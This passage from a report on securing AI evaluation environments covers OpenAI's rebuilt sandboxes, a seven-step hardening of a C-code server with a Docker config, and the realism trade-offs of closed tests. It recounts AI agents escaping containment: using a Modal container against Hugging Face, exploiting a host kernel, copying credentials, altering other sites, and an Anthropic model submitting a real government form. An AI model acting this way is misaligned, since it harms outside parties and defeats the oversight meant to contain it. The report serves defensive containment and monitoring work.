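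The responders' switch should also revoke every credential that the run could have read, and save the environment for investigators before destroying it. Ending OpenAI's runs would not have switched off the container at Modal or cancelled the tokens that agents had copied elsewhere. The US agencies also want operators to decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when a monitor fails, and to check that monitors, allowlists and shutdown tools work before any restart. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July with a package server that could still contact the internet.

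Staff may hesitate to stop an evaluation that has used a lot of computing time. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents saves an agent's state outside its container, so the work can continue from the last checkpoint in a new container. Stopping for a false alarm then wastes only minutes of work. If the alarm was real, responders should discard the saved state, since it may contain stolen credentials or other agents' instructions.

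### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI's rebuild is the most fully documented. On 20 July the company required a micro-VM for every workload in its container service, denied all outbound traffic at first, and blocked Artifactory, which it later removed. It also cut the service's private links to WebCache and prevented anyone from creating new public entry points. In August OpenAI published a longer plan that lists its measures under the heading "Changes made", but the wording shows that many were unfinished.

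| Area | In place by late August 2026 | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Virtual machines required for high-risk or untrusted code | Moving paused workloads to the new environment |
| Network | High-risk workloads barred from direct and indirect internet access, with controls at two layers | Narrowing outbound access across research clusters |
| Shared services | Artifactory removed from the container service | Isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain |
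| Security testing | First assessments by existing security teams | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| Alarms | Monitoring of reasoning and actions in training and tests that give tools to the strongest models | More sensors on host machines, decoys, automatic probes |
| Stopping | Responders can end an experiment, and must pause it if they cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes | A company-wide tool that stops runs by type, and automatic termination if nobody answers an alert |

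The ban on indirect access addresses the July escape most directly because it covers what a permitted service can contact. However, high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific workflows, and other research may get access to live web pages case by case. In May, agents used a similar earlier OpenAI service, WebCache, to change other sites. It is unclear from the plan whether the new service refuses requests that would do this.

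OpenAI also extended its isolation requirement to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. This would cover graders and other programs that open an agent's files, much as Hugging Face's workers opened datasets from strangers.

The work delayed training and required substantial computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on the company's latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads were waiting for migration. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A group that tests released models on small tasks would need much less than OpenAI, which was building Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking ability.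 The plan contains no test results, so outsiders cannot yet tell how secure the new environment is.

### Hardening a server that compiles and runs C code

In this example, a university group runs a server that accepts C programs over the internet, compiles and runs them, and returns the output. Several laboratories send it code written by their models. The server has no login, runs submissions as root in a container that stays up for weeks, can contact any address, and uses a cloud key from its environment to store results. The example is close to what is known of the CyberGym server on Modal, except that the cloud key is invented. The group could make seven changes, starting with the one that protects other people.

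1. **Remove outbound access.** The container that compiles and runs the code gets no network. A small front-end program outside it receives each submission, passes it in and returns the output. This change would have kept OpenAI's agents from using the Modal container against Hugging Face. It costs researchers little, because most C test programs need no network, but the group has to install any libraries beforehand.

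2. **Require a login.** Each laboratory gets a token that expires with its evaluation, and the server accepts connections only from that laboratory's addresses. The check belongs in front of the whole application, so that it also covers endpoints that someone adds later. It would have shut OpenAI's agents out of the Modal server, and a check of this kind would have protected Marimo notebooks, whose developers had left the login off one connection. Outside researchers would have to ask for access before they could reproduce a result.

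3. **Take away the secrets.** The front end keeps the cloud key and stores the results, and the group blocks the metadata service. Compilation has to happen inside the container too, because C source can tell the compiler to include other files, and the compiler's error messages may reveal what is in them. Hugging Face lost its first passwords in much the same way, through a file format that could refer to other files. Submitted programs could no longer fetch their own test data, so researchers would have to send it with the code.

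4. **Use a fresh container for each submission.** The front end destroys the container after the program finishes or reaches a time limit. OpenAI's agents used one container at Modal as a base for about four days, and they could not have done that with containers that lasted 30 seconds. If a CyberGym-sized evaluation made 20 submissions for each of its 1,507 tasks, one extra second per start would add about eight hours of machine time, or ten minutes spread over 50 containers. Researchers also lose the chance to log into a failed container and look around, so they need a private copy of the server for debugging.

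5. **Limit the number of requests.** The 30,140 submissions in that example, sent over the 11 hours that Inspect's full CyberGym run took, would average 46 a minute. A limit of 200 a minute for each token would leave room for bursts. A rate limit would not have prevented any of the break-ins, but it could have stopped agents from overloading OpenAI's package server on 4 July. Large evaluations might need to ask for a higher limit.

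6. **Strengthen the boundary with the host.** The group runs submissions under an ordinary account in gVisor or a micro-VM. This would have blocked the kernel exploit that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July, and it would have greatly limited the Judge0 flaws of 2024. Most C programs would run unchanged, with slower starts.

7. **Add an alarm and an off switch.** The group puts a decoy key in each container and has someone on call who can refuse new submissions, destroy running containers and revoke all tokens with one action. At Modal, an alarm on the first day would have given the owner about two days to act before Hugging Face lost any secrets. False alarms will sometimes interrupt a laboratory's run.

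The group can put many of these limits in the container's configuration file. In the format that Docker Compose uses, it would look like this:

```yaml
services:
  runner:
    image: c-runner:1.0
    network_mode: none        # no connections in or out
    user: "65534"             # an account without privileges
    read_only: true           # the program cannot alter the image
    tmpfs: ["/work:exec,size=64m,mode=1777"]   # scratch space
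    environment: { TMPDIR: /work }
    cap_drop: ["ALL"]         # none of root's separate powers
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    pids_limit: 64            # at most 64 processes and threads
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 512m
```

The front end becomes the most valuable target because it holds the cloud key and controls the containers. It should pass submissions along without interpreting them. The order of changes also assumes that code can't escape the first container. Code that escapes to the host could use the host's network connection and read the front end's key, so a group that expects submissions from strong hacking models should make the sixth change before opening the server.

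### Realism

Real intruders search the web, download tools and read documentation, so a model that cannot do these things in a test may look less dangerous than it is. AISI gave its agents open internet access in July for this reason. Irregular also holds that models need internet access for a full test of their hacking ability (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). OpenAI's agents provide some support for this view. On 19 July, they took over a host using a public exploit they had downloaded and adapted, a skill that an offline test without a collection of known exploits would not have measured.

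Most of the environments in the 2026 incidents were supposed to be closed. OpenAI and Irregular had already accepted the loss of realism, so closing their networks properly would have had no further drawback. AISI's test was the main exception, and OpenAI reports that its model's two unsanctioned actions there were not needed to complete the task. Open access can also make results misleading, because many benchmarks have published solutions and a model may find one instead of solving the task.

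AISI is designing new network controls for its cyber exercises that keep them as realistic as possible, and it already used fine-grained controls in its other evaluations. When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses requests for internet access, and of isolation, credentials and stop conditions at outside testers.

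A closed exercise can include much of what an attacker would get online, such as security tools, manuals and an archive of public exploits. If a model then fails, the evaluator may not know whether it lacked the skill or a file it needed. Logging blocked network requests would help to show which, and evaluators could add what was missing and repeat the run. They could also run a small sample of tasks with live access, under constant supervision, to estimate how much the closed setting lowers the score. AISI's exercise had only 122 runs, so supervising a sample seems practical.

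Network restrictions limit web-browsing tests the most, because these tests need websites. Evaluators can use recorded copies of sites, where submitted forms reach nobody, although a copy cannot reproduce everything a live site does. They also have to block the rest of the internet during these tests. One of Anthropic's models submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy.
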